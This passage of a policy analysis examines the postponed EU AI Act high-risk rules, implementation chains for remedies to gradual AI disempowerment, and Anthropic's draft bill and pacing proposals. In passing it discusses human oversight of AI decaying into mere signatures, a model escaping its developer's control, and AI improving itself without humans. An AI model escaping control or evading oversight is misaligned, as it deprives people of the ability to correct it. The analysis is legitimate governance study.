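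The sixteen-month delay therefore also exempts systems released during those months, unless they later change significantly. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers update software often, so if authorities count a newly trained model as a significant change, most exempt systems will come under the rules fairly soon. If authorities define the term narrowly, companies will have a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

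Nobody has enforced the high-risk rules, because there are no duties to enforce yet. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and Marcelin notes researchers' concern that it could be uneven across countries. The Commission's AI Office, which alone supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, is already at work, and its resources give some idea of how difficult enforcement is. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained this autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

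### A moving date or a fixed one

By the autumn of 2025 the standards organisations had missed two deadlines, and most governments had missed theirs. In November the Commission proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and the duties for products twelve months after. If the confirmation never came, the duties would begin anyway, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

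Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates and dropped the rest. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

| Design | If standards are ready early | If standards are late |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | Stand-alone duties begin on 2 August 2026 | They begin on the same day, without standards |
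| November 2025 proposal | They begin six months after the Commission's confirmation | They begin on 2 December 2027, without standards |
| 2026 law | They begin on 2 December 2027 | They begin on the same day, without standards |

Under the proposal, the rules could not have started later than under the law that replaced it, and they might have started earlier. An earlier start would have required the Commission to confirm by the beginning of June 2027 that the support for stand-alone systems was ready. That would have been possible but tight, since two standards were not due for consultation until September 2026 and one had been published by that October. Legislators therefore probably delayed the rules by a few months at most.

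In exchange they got a simpler chain, because a start that depends on readiness adds a Commission decision that companies can try to influence. Companies that wanted more time could have argued that the standards were inadequate, or gone to court to challenge a decision that the standards were ready. Companies also help write the standards, so some with an interest in delay would have helped determine the start date. The proposal's final dates limited this risk. Without them, one unfinished standard could have held up the rules indefinitely.

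Companies also find a fixed date easier to plan for. Under the proposal they might have had only six months' notice. The Council of the European Union's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents greater legal certainty as one of the new law's main benefits.

A fixed date does not make anybody finish the preparations. Under the amending law's preamble, the Commission should ensure that the supporting measures are in place "in due time", but the preamble sets no penalty if they are not. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose, as in 2026, between starting without them and postponing again. They now know that they can postpone quickly, since the law that delayed the Act took about seven months to pass, compared with about three years for the Act itself.

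### Repair or retreat

The official explanation for the postponement is that the timetable had become unworkable. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union blame delays in standards, guidance and national authorities, and argue that the added costs to companies would have been too high to justify keeping the date. Danish Standards likewise says the aim was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by Orrick, a law firm that advises companies, also calls the standards a major challenge that helped drive the extension.

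The record supports much of this. On 2 August 2026 none of the standards was available, and in most countries it was unclear who would have inspected companies or heard complaints. Duties that begin this way tend to burden the firms that try hardest to comply, while others wait to see whether anyone checks. New York's hiring law had a similar problem.

Unlike Colorado's legislators, the EU kept the main requirements for stand-alone systems when it changed the date they apply. The amendment also gave the AI Office more power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

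Critics see a retreat, and they also have evidence. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that the Act had become a cautionary tale and that fears about competitiveness had slowed its implementation. The Council announced the amendment as part of a series of ten packages to cut red tape, which followed a call by European leaders for a "simplification revolution". The minister who spoke for the Council began by praising the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

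Some of the changes may be sensible but have little to do with missing standards, such as a late standard on data quality. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. They also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements under the separate law on machines by August 2028. Finally, they softened the duty to train staff who work with AI.

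The case for repair is also incomplete. The missing standards made compliance harder and more expensive, but a company could still have complied without them. The governments that voted for the delay in the Council had themselves failed to appoint their authorities, and Parliament and the Council cited that failure as a reason to move the date. A deadline puts little pressure on an actor that can help postpone it, which is a problem for any policy whose legislators also have to carry out some of its steps.

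The two accounts are compatible. By the summer of 2026 some delay was hard to avoid, and companies that disliked the rules had good reason to welcome it and ask for more. Events before December 2027 will help to show which motive mattered more. If the remaining standards appear, the governments appoint their authorities and the duties begin on time, the postponement will look like a practical fix. A second postponement after the preparations were complete would be very hard to explain that way.

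## The chains of action behind proposals to reduce structural AI risk

The European rules for high-risk AI have a legal text, a list of authorities and a start date. Most proposed remedies for structural AI risk are at a much earlier stage. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) sort their proposed remedies into four groups: measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and aligning whole social systems with human interests. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

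A remedy needs an actor and an action before anyone can write out its chain of steps. The table shows whether each of the paper's main suggestions has both.

| Suggestion | Act | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions | Definite | None, though a statistics office is the obvious choice |
| Require human oversight of critical decisions | Definite once someone defines "critical" | A legislature and a regulator, by implication |
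| Restrict AI ownership of assets | Definite | A legislature, by implication |
| Tax AI revenues | Definite | Governments, by implication |
| Support cultural norms that favour human agency | Vague | None |
| Require AI output that people can understand | Definite once someone has a test for it | A regulator, by implication |
| Develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests | Partly definite | None |
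| Make democratic processes faster and more representative | Vague | None |
| Make institutions robust to human obsolescence | A goal without an act | None |
| Align whole social systems | Research into what the act would be | Researchers |

The limits on AI are the most concrete group, probably because governments have long experience of regulating and taxing companies. The suggestions for strengthening human influence are much less settled, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt even the most obvious of them. They say a direct democracy, for example, might serve citizens no better in the long run because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. For the fourth group, they admit that there is no "compelling positive vision" of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep real influence.

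That is a reasonable position for a research paper about a new problem. But a legislator cannot introduce a bill to align civilisation, and nobody can sensibly estimate its chance of success. Three of the more definite suggestions can serve as examples of full chains: measurement, mandatory human oversight, and a tax that several countries adopt together.

### Measuring AI's share of output and decisions

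| Step | Actor | Required act | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legislature or finance ministry | Orders the statistics office to measure AI's role and pays for the work | The money goes to more urgent statistics |
| 2 | Statistics office | Defines AI's share of output and a decision "made mainly by AI" | No definition fits the records that companies keep |
| 3 | Companies | Report their use of AI accurately | They report every decision that a manager signed as human |
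| 4 | Statistics office | Publishes comparable figures every year | The method changes with the technology, so no trend is visible |
| 5 | Government | Settles what level of AI influence calls for a response | Nobody knows where the danger begins |
| 6 | Legislature or regulator | Responds when the figures reach that level | A more visible crisis takes priority |
| 7 | Companies and public bodies | Change what they do, so that people regain influence | The response is too weak or too late |

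The definition in step 2 is difficult because AI's share of income can be measured in more than one way. Statisticians usually divide the income from production between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues want AI to be a separate category. Suppose a hypothetical company produces $10 million of value a year, of which $6 million goes to its staff and $4 million to its owners. It then replaces half its staff with an AI service that costs $1 million, so payroll falls to $3 million and profit rises to $6 million. AI's share of the $10 million is 10 percent if statisticians count the price of the service, but 30 percent if they count the wages it replaced.

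The choice of method matters more as AI gets cheaper. If the same service later costs $100,000, the first method gives a share of 1 percent, although the company depends on AI as much as before. The second method avoids this problem but requires an estimate, less reliable every year, of what people would have earned in jobs that no longer exist.

Corporate decisions are even harder to count, because companies keep no accounts of them. If an AI system ranks ten possible acquisitions and the board approves the first on the list, the company can truthfully report that its board made the decision. Researchers also have no agreed way to separate AI that helps people decide from AI that decides for them. The paper lists how to draw this distinction as an open question, along with the level at which a loss of influence becomes critical.

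That second question determines whether anybody acts. Suppose AI's share of output rises from 8 to 11 percent in a year. A finance ministry may well treat the rise as good news about productivity, since the economy could look healthy while people's influence over it shrinks. Unless the government has accepted a threshold in advance, each new figure will lead to another argument about whether it is bad.

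Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will keep favouring visible crises over slow structural harm, and that each crisis also draws away analysts who could have worked on prevention. The argument is theoretical, but the American record gives it some support. Federal agencies were slow to act on auditors' AI recommendations even though these named the agency and the task, which a statistic on AI's share of GDP would not do.

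Labour's share of output is an easier indicator for governments to use, because statisticians already publish it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it has been around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. A steep fall would be a warning, and governments could detect it without a new law, definition or company survey. But the fall could have causes other than AI, and it would not show who was making the decisions.

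### A law requiring human oversight

The second chain is a national law under which a person must oversee every critical decision that an AI system makes or recommends.

| Step | Actor | Required act | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsorship | A legislator | Introduces a bill and gets it a hearing | The harm is slow and has few victims who can testify |
| 2. Passage | Legislature and head of government | Adopt the bill with its main duty intact | Companies win broad exemptions or a veto |
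| 3. Mandate and budget | Legislature and finance ministry | Give an agency legal power, staff and money | The agency gets the power but few staff |
| 4. Definition of critical decisions | The agency | Lists the decisions that the law covers | Each company judges for itself whether it is covered |
| 5. Technical standard | A standards body | Turns "human oversight" into a procedure that an inspector can check | The standard comes late or covers only paperwork |
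| 6. Accredited inspectors | An accreditation authority | Approves enough competent inspectors | Too few are ready when the duties begin |
| 7. Company compliance | Companies | Give overseers time, training and the power to refuse | Overseers get a few seconds for each case |
| 8. Enforcement | The agency | Finds and penalises violations | It waits for complaints that never arrive |
| 9. Court review | Judges | Uphold the law and its penalties | A court suspends or narrows the law |
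| 10. Real human influence | Overseers | Change the outcome when the system is wrong | They sign whatever the system proposes |

Most of these failures have already happened with laws in Colorado, New York or the European Union. Each case covers only part of the chain, so together they do not give a measured failure rate for all ten steps.

As an illustration, give every step an independent 0.8 chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is then

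0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

The next table varies the chance of the weakest step and keeps the other nine equal to one another. All the figures are invented.

| Chance of the weakest step | Overall, if the other nine are at 0.8 | Overall, if the other nine are at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.315 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.063 |

If one of the ten steps has only a 0.1 chance of success, raising the other nine from 0.8 to 0.95 brings the chance that all ten succeed to 0.063. Those improvements would take a great deal of work by legislators, standards writers and inspectors, and the result would still be lower than the 0.107 from ten steps at 0.8. It therefore matters a lot which step is weakest, and there is a good case that it is the tenth.

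### When the overseer only signs

Officials can complete the first six steps by voting, appropriating funds, publishing or accrediting. Companies can hire overseers, and courts can uphold fines. Step 10, however, requires that the outcome would have been different if the overseer had judged the case differently. A legislature can order a company to obtain the overseer's signature and allow ten minutes for each case, but it cannot ensure by law that the overseer's judgment affects the outcome.

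Records of an overseer's work may not show whether the overseer is correcting errors. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two overseers each overturn 20. One reads the cases and overturns only wrong decisions, while the other picks cases at random to look busy.

| Result for 1,000 decisions | Careful overseer | Random overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overturned | 20 | 20 |
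| Wrong decisions corrected | 20 | 1 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 30 | 68 |

An inspector will find that both overseers overrule the system 2 percent of the time, even though the second leaves more mistakes than the system would have made alone. To tell them apart, the inspector could plant cases with known errors and count how many each overseer catches. This would work for loan applications with a falsified income, but it would be much harder for decisions to close a factory or change a welfare formula, which have no agreed right answer.

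Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect oversight to become a formality. AI systems may do too much work, too quickly, for people to follow, and a person who wants to check a complicated decision may need another AI system to explain it. Oversight boards could therefore remain in place but have little control over what happens. Sahoo adds that people lose the skill of judging if they seldom use it. If so, an overseer who catches errors in the first year of the law may miss them in the tenth, even with unchanged legal powers.

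Competition makes this worse. A company with careful overseers will be slower than a rival whose overseers sign everything, and the advantage of signing everything grows as AI improves. This is the mechanism behind the paper's warning that limits on AI invite more evasion the more value they sacrifice. In the simplest model, a company that cares only about money will evade a rule if

*g* > *c* × *F*

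where *g* is what it gains by evading, *c* is the chance that the agency catches it, and *F* is the fine. With a 20 percent chance of a $5 million fine, evasion pays whenever it saves more than $1 million. A fine that works when careful oversight costs $500,000 a year will fail once it costs $2 million. Many companies obey laws for other reasons, but the model shows why a penalty that legislators fixed in 2027 might deter very few companies by 2032.

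Companies can evade oversight without breaking the law. If the technical standard requires a named overseer and a signed record, a company can comply fully and still let the system decide. The first nine steps will then have succeeded, and the remaining failure is one of design. Good inspectors could even reinforce the problem, because companies will put their effort into whatever the inspectors check.

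Even when overseers do have influence, they work for the company, whose interests may differ from those of the people its decisions affect. A loan officer who overrules an AI system to increase the bank's profit is exercising human influence, but applicants gain nothing from it. Gradual disempowerment is about the influence of people in general over the systems they live under, so a law that preserves the judgement of a few thousand overseers may protect only a small part of that influence.

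### Coordinated taxes on AI revenues

In the third chain, several governments agree to tax companies' revenue from AI and spend the money in ways that keep people involved in the economy.

| Step | Actor | Required act | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A group of finance ministries | Open negotiations and bring in the countries that matter | The countries with the largest AI companies stay away |
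| 2 | Negotiators | Agree what counts as AI revenue | Each country defines it to spare its own companies |
| 3 | Negotiators | Agree a minimum rate and which country taxes which revenue | They settle on a rate too low to change anything |
| 4 | National legislatures | Each write the agreement into law | Each waits for the others to go first |
| 5 | Tax authorities | Assess and collect the tax | Companies relabel the revenue or move it abroad |
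| 6 | Later governments | Keep the tax at the agreed rate | One country cuts its rate to attract data centres |
| 7 | Legislatures | Spend the money on human participation | It goes into the general budget |
| 8 | Citizens and governments | Citizens keep enough influence that governments still need their support | Citizens come to depend on payments from a state that no longer depends on them |

Step 2 has the same measurement problem as the first chain, but with money at stake. A search company, a bank and a car maker may all use AI in everything they sell, and none of them has to list AI revenue separately. A narrow definition, such as fees for access to AI models, would be easy to apply but would exclude a bank that replaced its staff with its own model.

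The tax is also weaker if companies can avoid it cheaply. If a company with $1 billion of taxable AI revenue can move that revenue to an untaxed country at a cost of $40 million a year, any rate above 4 percent gives it a reason to do so. Governments could prevent some of this by taxing sales to domestic customers, wherever the seller is, but their own exporters would still pay more for AI than foreign rivals do.

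Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI will be much less effective unless many countries adopt them. If only a few countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may become those where people have the least influence. How many countries must take part depends on the design of the agreement.

Step 8 is the equivalent of the overseer's signature in the second chain, because governments could collect every dollar and still fail. The argument for this is in the paper's own discussion of how one social system affects another. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, so rulers have less reason to listen to those citizens. A state funded by AI taxes could develop in the same way. Payments to citizens would protect them from poverty but also give the government economic leverage over them.

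The proposal that governments use part of the revenue to subsidise human work in key sectors is better than relying on payments alone, because it keeps people in positions where they make decisions. But it may not restore their bargaining power, because an employer that keeps people on only because of a subsidy loses little if they strike. The tax could still be worth having, since an AI economy without redistribution might be much worse, but it is unclear whether it would increase or reduce people's political influence.

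Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps" on the way to better solutions, because such measures can be evaded and need international cooperation. Sahoo reaches a similar view with a simulation in which human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, and within 25 to 35 years with procedures for challenging AI decisions and some attention reserved for high-impact problems. These figures come from the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real institutions. But if a remedy can only delay the problem, a law that took eight years to pass through all ten steps could use up much of that delay.

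### Whether the diagnosis is right

All three chains are based on the assumption that AI will weaken people's influence in roughly the way the 2025 paper describes. If that assumption is wrong, a government could carry out its remedy perfectly and still fail to address the actual problem.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force and society as something it acts on. Jedlička finds feedback loops that worsen the loss of influence but none that slow it. People in these scenarios do not organise or fight back on any serious scale, which would be unusual by historical standards. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, different choices in different countries, and perhaps a major social conflict that begins because people expect the predicted harm, before AI is powerful enough to cause it.

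The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to resist it. They answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while states can use AI for surveillance and policing that would make protest less effective. But these answers apply best late in the process. Strikes and elections keep much of their force while employers and armies still need people, so the dispute depends largely on whether opposition forms before people lose the means to make it effective.

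There are early signs that it does form. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) includes the assessment that American voters used the November 2026 midterms to show they were "unhappy about AI", and reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. One election is a small sample, and voters may have been thinking more about jobs or data centres than about their long-term influence.

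If Jedlička is right, the chains would need different steps. Sponsorship and passage might be easier than they look, because a public backlash could get a bill passed within months. The later steps might be harder, since a law that legislators write in the middle of a conflict will probably address whatever angered people most. A government might also do more good by protecting unions, courts and elections than by appointing overseers. Measurement is useful whether or not Jedlička is right. The case for a law on human oversight depends more on the original diagnosis, because it assumes that people lose influence through individual decisions that a person could have stopped.

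Jedlička's alternative relies on historical analogies, which Jedlička describes as mainly a way to suggest patterns, so it is not a forecast either. The future it describes is no safer than a gradual one. Still, the alternative weakens the case for committing to one long chain of action based on one scenario.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

Two recent American proposals from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, show how a design can add approvals in one place and remove them in another. They mainly concern catastrophes such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they also matter for structural risk, because a government that cannot slow the leading companies will have less time to complete any of the chains above.

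On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. Independent evaluators would check AI companies' models and would have to notify the Department of Commerce of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence. The company under evaluation could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

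Blocking a model would be much harder. Commerce would have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington, DC, would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

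Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

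Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a very different design in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay sets out five principles for legislation, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains what each would require of companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed third parties would test the models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

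| Point in the chain | Draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals before an outside evaluator can start | None, only registration | One licence |
| Approvals a company needs before release | None | At least one, from the tester |
| Approvals needed to block a dangerous model | Two, from Commerce and a court | One, from the tester or the government |
| Approvals before the waiting period begins | No general waiting period | None, once someone has judged that the model is much more capable |
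| Other ways to block a model | Closed to other agencies, and to states on grounds of catastrophic risk | States could go further in most areas |

The count for the outline is provisional because Amodei has not published statutory text. For example, the law might let companies appeal a refusal, which would add a court.

Simply counting approvals would be misleading here, because an extra approval makes a release less likely if the company needs it, but makes a block less likely if the government needs it. The draft bill removed an approval from the evaluators, who were supposed to find the danger, and added one for the department that was supposed to stop it.

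Suppose that a model is dangerous, that officials recognise this 70 percent of the time, and that a court agrees with them 60 percent of the time. Under the draft bill, the chance of blocking the model is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Under Amodei's outline, it is 0.7 if the company accepts the refusal and 0.42 if the company always sues. A company that sues under Amodei's outline must withhold the model during the case unless a judge orders otherwise, whereas under the draft bill people could use the model in the meantime.

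Removing the licence also has a drawback that is not reflected in the count. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. More auditors would be available, and sooner, but their approval might mean much less. The European Union's shortage of assessment bodies shows the opposite danger, that a licensing requirement can delay every later step.

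Requiring a court's approval as well would protect companies from officials who block a safe model out of error or spite. Hashim thinks the bill reflects the fears of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted. The fear is understandable, but the draft also banned other routes and permanently denied Commerce the power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have corrected a mistake. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

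Neither proposal would do much directly about gradual disempowerment. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over an imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model, and a slow loss of human influence involves none of these. Amodei's waiting period comes closer, because it addresses a race in which each company speeds up for fear of the others. But it would slow only the development of new models, and companies could still replace people with the models they already have.

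Anthropic has begun a version of the wait on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competition. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. These steps needed only one company's consent and took effect immediately, but Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

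A legally required wait would bind every American competitor, which is the main reason to want one, but not companies in China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If one wait of 60 to 90 days delayed progress by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller because other research could continue.

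As of early December 2026, neither proposal appears to have a sponsor in Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the October draft as a translation of the company's existing policy ideas for a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He has promised to revise its wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". The draft left out the ideas on pacing because the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". That position is hard to reconcile with the October draft.

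The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that provides for licensed evaluators, is further along. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should help any AI bill through the early steps. But Stanton expects the White House may be unwelcoming, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Time may be the harder constraint. In June, Amodei (2026) complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses. His co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. If that happens in 2027 and Congress keeps to its usual pace, the waiting period would become law only after the self-improvement it is supposed to slow down has begun.

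## Designs that need fewer approvals

When a legislature is likely to act too late, policy designers can look for a route that avoids it. They can use powers that an agency already holds, write rules that need no further legislation, let a proposal take effect unless someone blocks it, negotiate several clearances together, or give the whole task to a single body. Each option shortens the chain but involves a trade-off.

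### Powers an agency already holds

An agency that already has authority over a problem can act without a new statute, which is often the step least likely to happen. For example, in May 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, published guidance on how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to hiring software. Under the guidance, an employer could be liable if its software rejected one group much more often than another, even if another company had built the software.

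The commission took the guidance off its website in January 2025, soon after the change of government. The 1964 Act still applies, so a rejected applicant can sue, but employers no longer have an official explanation of what the Act requires of them. An agency can usually undo what it did on its own authority as quickly as it did it.

Old statutes can also fit new technology badly, and a company can argue in court that an agency relying on one has exceeded its powers. That argument has become easier to win in America since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, because judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading. Avoiding the legislature by relying on an old statute therefore leaves more for the courts to decide.

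An existing agency may lack the power it needs. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecoms and energy networks, to supervise the market for AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Germany therefore didn't have to found a new regulator, but parliament still had to pass a law giving the agency this task. TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, welcomed the choice in its statement *KI-MIG* after the upper house cleared the law, and called for quickly building the capacity to do the work.

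### Rules that start by themselves

Many statutes require an agency to write detailed rules, and companies' duties do not change until it has done so. Legislators can remove that step by putting the duties in the statute itself. The EU has a similar choice between a directive, which member states must turn into national law, and a regulation, which applies directly. The AI Act is a regulation, so companies' duties under it need no national legislation, although many governments have had to pass laws to empower the authorities that enforce them. But legislators who write the duties themselves have to settle technical details in advance and can correct them only by passing another law. A threshold that suits this year's models may be useless in two years, and an agency could change it sooner.

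Legislators can also set a consequence that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes, group by group. If a waste still had no standard by the final deadline, companies could no longer dispose of it on land. Officials called these clauses "hammers". The agency finished the last group in May 1990, the month the ban was due. Companies usually gain from delay because they can carry on as before until the rules take effect. Here they would have lost their cheapest way to dispose of waste, so they had a reason to want the standards on time.

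Such a default works only if legislators do not change it, but European legislators postponed the start date of the high-risk rules when preparations were late.

A gentler default lets a decision take effect unless someone objects. Suppose a committee would approve a rule 30 percent of the time, reject it 20 percent of the time, and otherwise never act on it. The rule has a 30 percent chance of taking effect if it needs the committee's approval, but an 80 percent chance if it takes effect unless the committee objects. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add a new use to the list of high-risk systems unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, usually within three months.

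The method helps only with actors who would have done nothing, so it is little help against a determined opponent. It also counts silence as consent. A busy committee that stays silent may be content with the rule, but people affected by the rule may have stayed silent because nobody told them about it.

### Negotiating a package

A *package* is a set of clearances that the parties negotiate together and grant or refuse as one. Bowen's 1982 critique of the multiplication model used packages to explain how a long programme might succeed. If each package has a 0.95 chance of agreement, the chance that all ten packages are agreed is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, compared with 0.028 for seventy separate clearances at the same rate.

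The comparison implicitly assumes that the parties agree to a package as easily as to one clearance. If ten packages cover 70 clearances, each contains seven on average. If each clearance independently has a 0.8 chance of approval, a package of seven has a chance of 0.8⁷, or 0.21, and all ten packages are no more likely to succeed than the 70 separate clearances.

| Chance of each item | Seven independent items all succeed | Ten packages of seven such items | Ten packages, each as easy as one item |
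|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.00000016 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.0006 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.60 |

Bundling the items therefore helps only if the parties trade some for others, which they can do when they care about different things. In the next example, which uses invented values, a regulator wants surprise inspections and a company wants an extra year to prepare.

| Item | Value to the company | Value to the regulator |
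|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspections | −3 | +5 |
| An extra year to prepare | +5 | −3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

If the company and the regulator negotiate the items separately, the company refuses the inspections and the regulator refuses the extra year. If they negotiate them together, both items pass. But if the company disliked both items, combining them would give it more reason to refuse.

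EDA tried something like this in Oakland when it linked the Port's request for more money to World Airways' promises about jobs. The attempt may have failed partly because the Port would have received the money, while the airline had to make the promises. A trade works best when the party that makes the concession also gets the reward, and when its negotiators can commit the people they represent.

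Legislators voting on a package also can't accept the good parts and refuse the bad ones. The EU law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the final vote, members of the European Parliament could not have the ban without the delay. The ban gave those who disliked the delay a reason to vote for the law, though nobody has shown how many votes it won. One unpopular item can also cause a whole package to fail, even when the other items would have passed alone.

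### Starting from the behaviour

In *Backward Mapping* (1979), Richard Elmore, a scholar of education policy, proposed building the chain up from the problem instead of starting with a long chain and cutting steps, as the previous methods do. The designer first describes the behaviour that causes the problem and finds the organisation closest to it. The designer then asks how far that organisation can change the behaviour and what it would need to do so. The designer moves up a level only if the organisation needs something from that level, such as money or legal authority, and stops at the fewest actors who can produce the change.

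In a welfare office where an AI system recommends who should lose a benefit and a caseworker signs the letters, a policy might aim to stop caseworkers from signing letters that wrongly end a benefit. To do this, a caseworker could need twenty minutes per file, the power to refuse a recommendation, and a manager who does not count refusals as lost time. The head of the office can provide all of that, perhaps with a slightly larger budget. This chain has three or four actors and needs no technical standard, because the government is regulating its own staff.

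The method helps less with a private bank, whose managers profit from quick signatures. The designer then has to involve someone higher up who can change the bank's incentives, which restores most of the long chain. Gradual disempowerment is harder still to address, because it is the sum of many thousands of reasonable decisions to automate, and nobody close to those decisions has both the power and a reason to change their combined effect.

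Linder and Peters objected that under backward mapping, governments choose goals that existing organisations can meet with little disruption. They also thought it undemocratic to let junior officials shape policy when voters had elected others to do it. In an example they borrowed from the British scholars Hogwood and Gunn, a home secretary who wants better relations between the police and young black people should not treat officers' racist habits on the street as something to work around.

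The police example is a good argument against adopting whatever staff prefer as policy. It is a weaker argument against using backward mapping to search for actors. The designer would identify the racist treatment as the behaviour to change and ask who can stop it. A minister can choose the goal and still ask the people nearest to the problem what it would take to reach it.

A powerful supporter can also improve a chain without removing any of its steps. In *The Implementation Game* (1977), the political scientist Eugene Bardach called such a supporter a *fixer*, someone who keeps watching a programme after its adoption and repeatedly intervenes when it gets stuck. His example was Frank Lanterman, a California legislator who sponsored a 1967 law limiting the power to commit people to mental hospitals and then followed its progress through the agencies for years.

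If a fixer reverses half of all refusals, a step's chance of approval rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The chance of passing all ten steps then rises from 0.11 to 0.35, about as much as removing five steps would achieve. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a committed supporter can help more than a simpler procedure. However, the programme then depends on one person, who may retire, lose an election or be outmatched. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, kept working on it for two years afterwards but could not save its main duty.

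### Fewer levels of government

Evidence on whether shorter chains work better is scarce, but Danish employment services offer one comparison. State offices served unemployed people with unemployment insurance, while municipalities, each with its own elected council, served those on social assistance. Winter, Dinesen and May (2007) found in *Implementation Regimes and Street-Level Bureaucrats* that state caseworkers were closer to national policy, which stressed getting people into work quickly.

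This fits the belief Hupe examined, that extra links between intention and result make the two less likely to match. But the comparison supports shorter chains only weakly, because the insured clients were easier to place, which may explain some or all of the difference. A caseworker can easily follow a policy of quick placement when the client left a job last month, but may have good reason to depart from it when the client is ill or has never worked.

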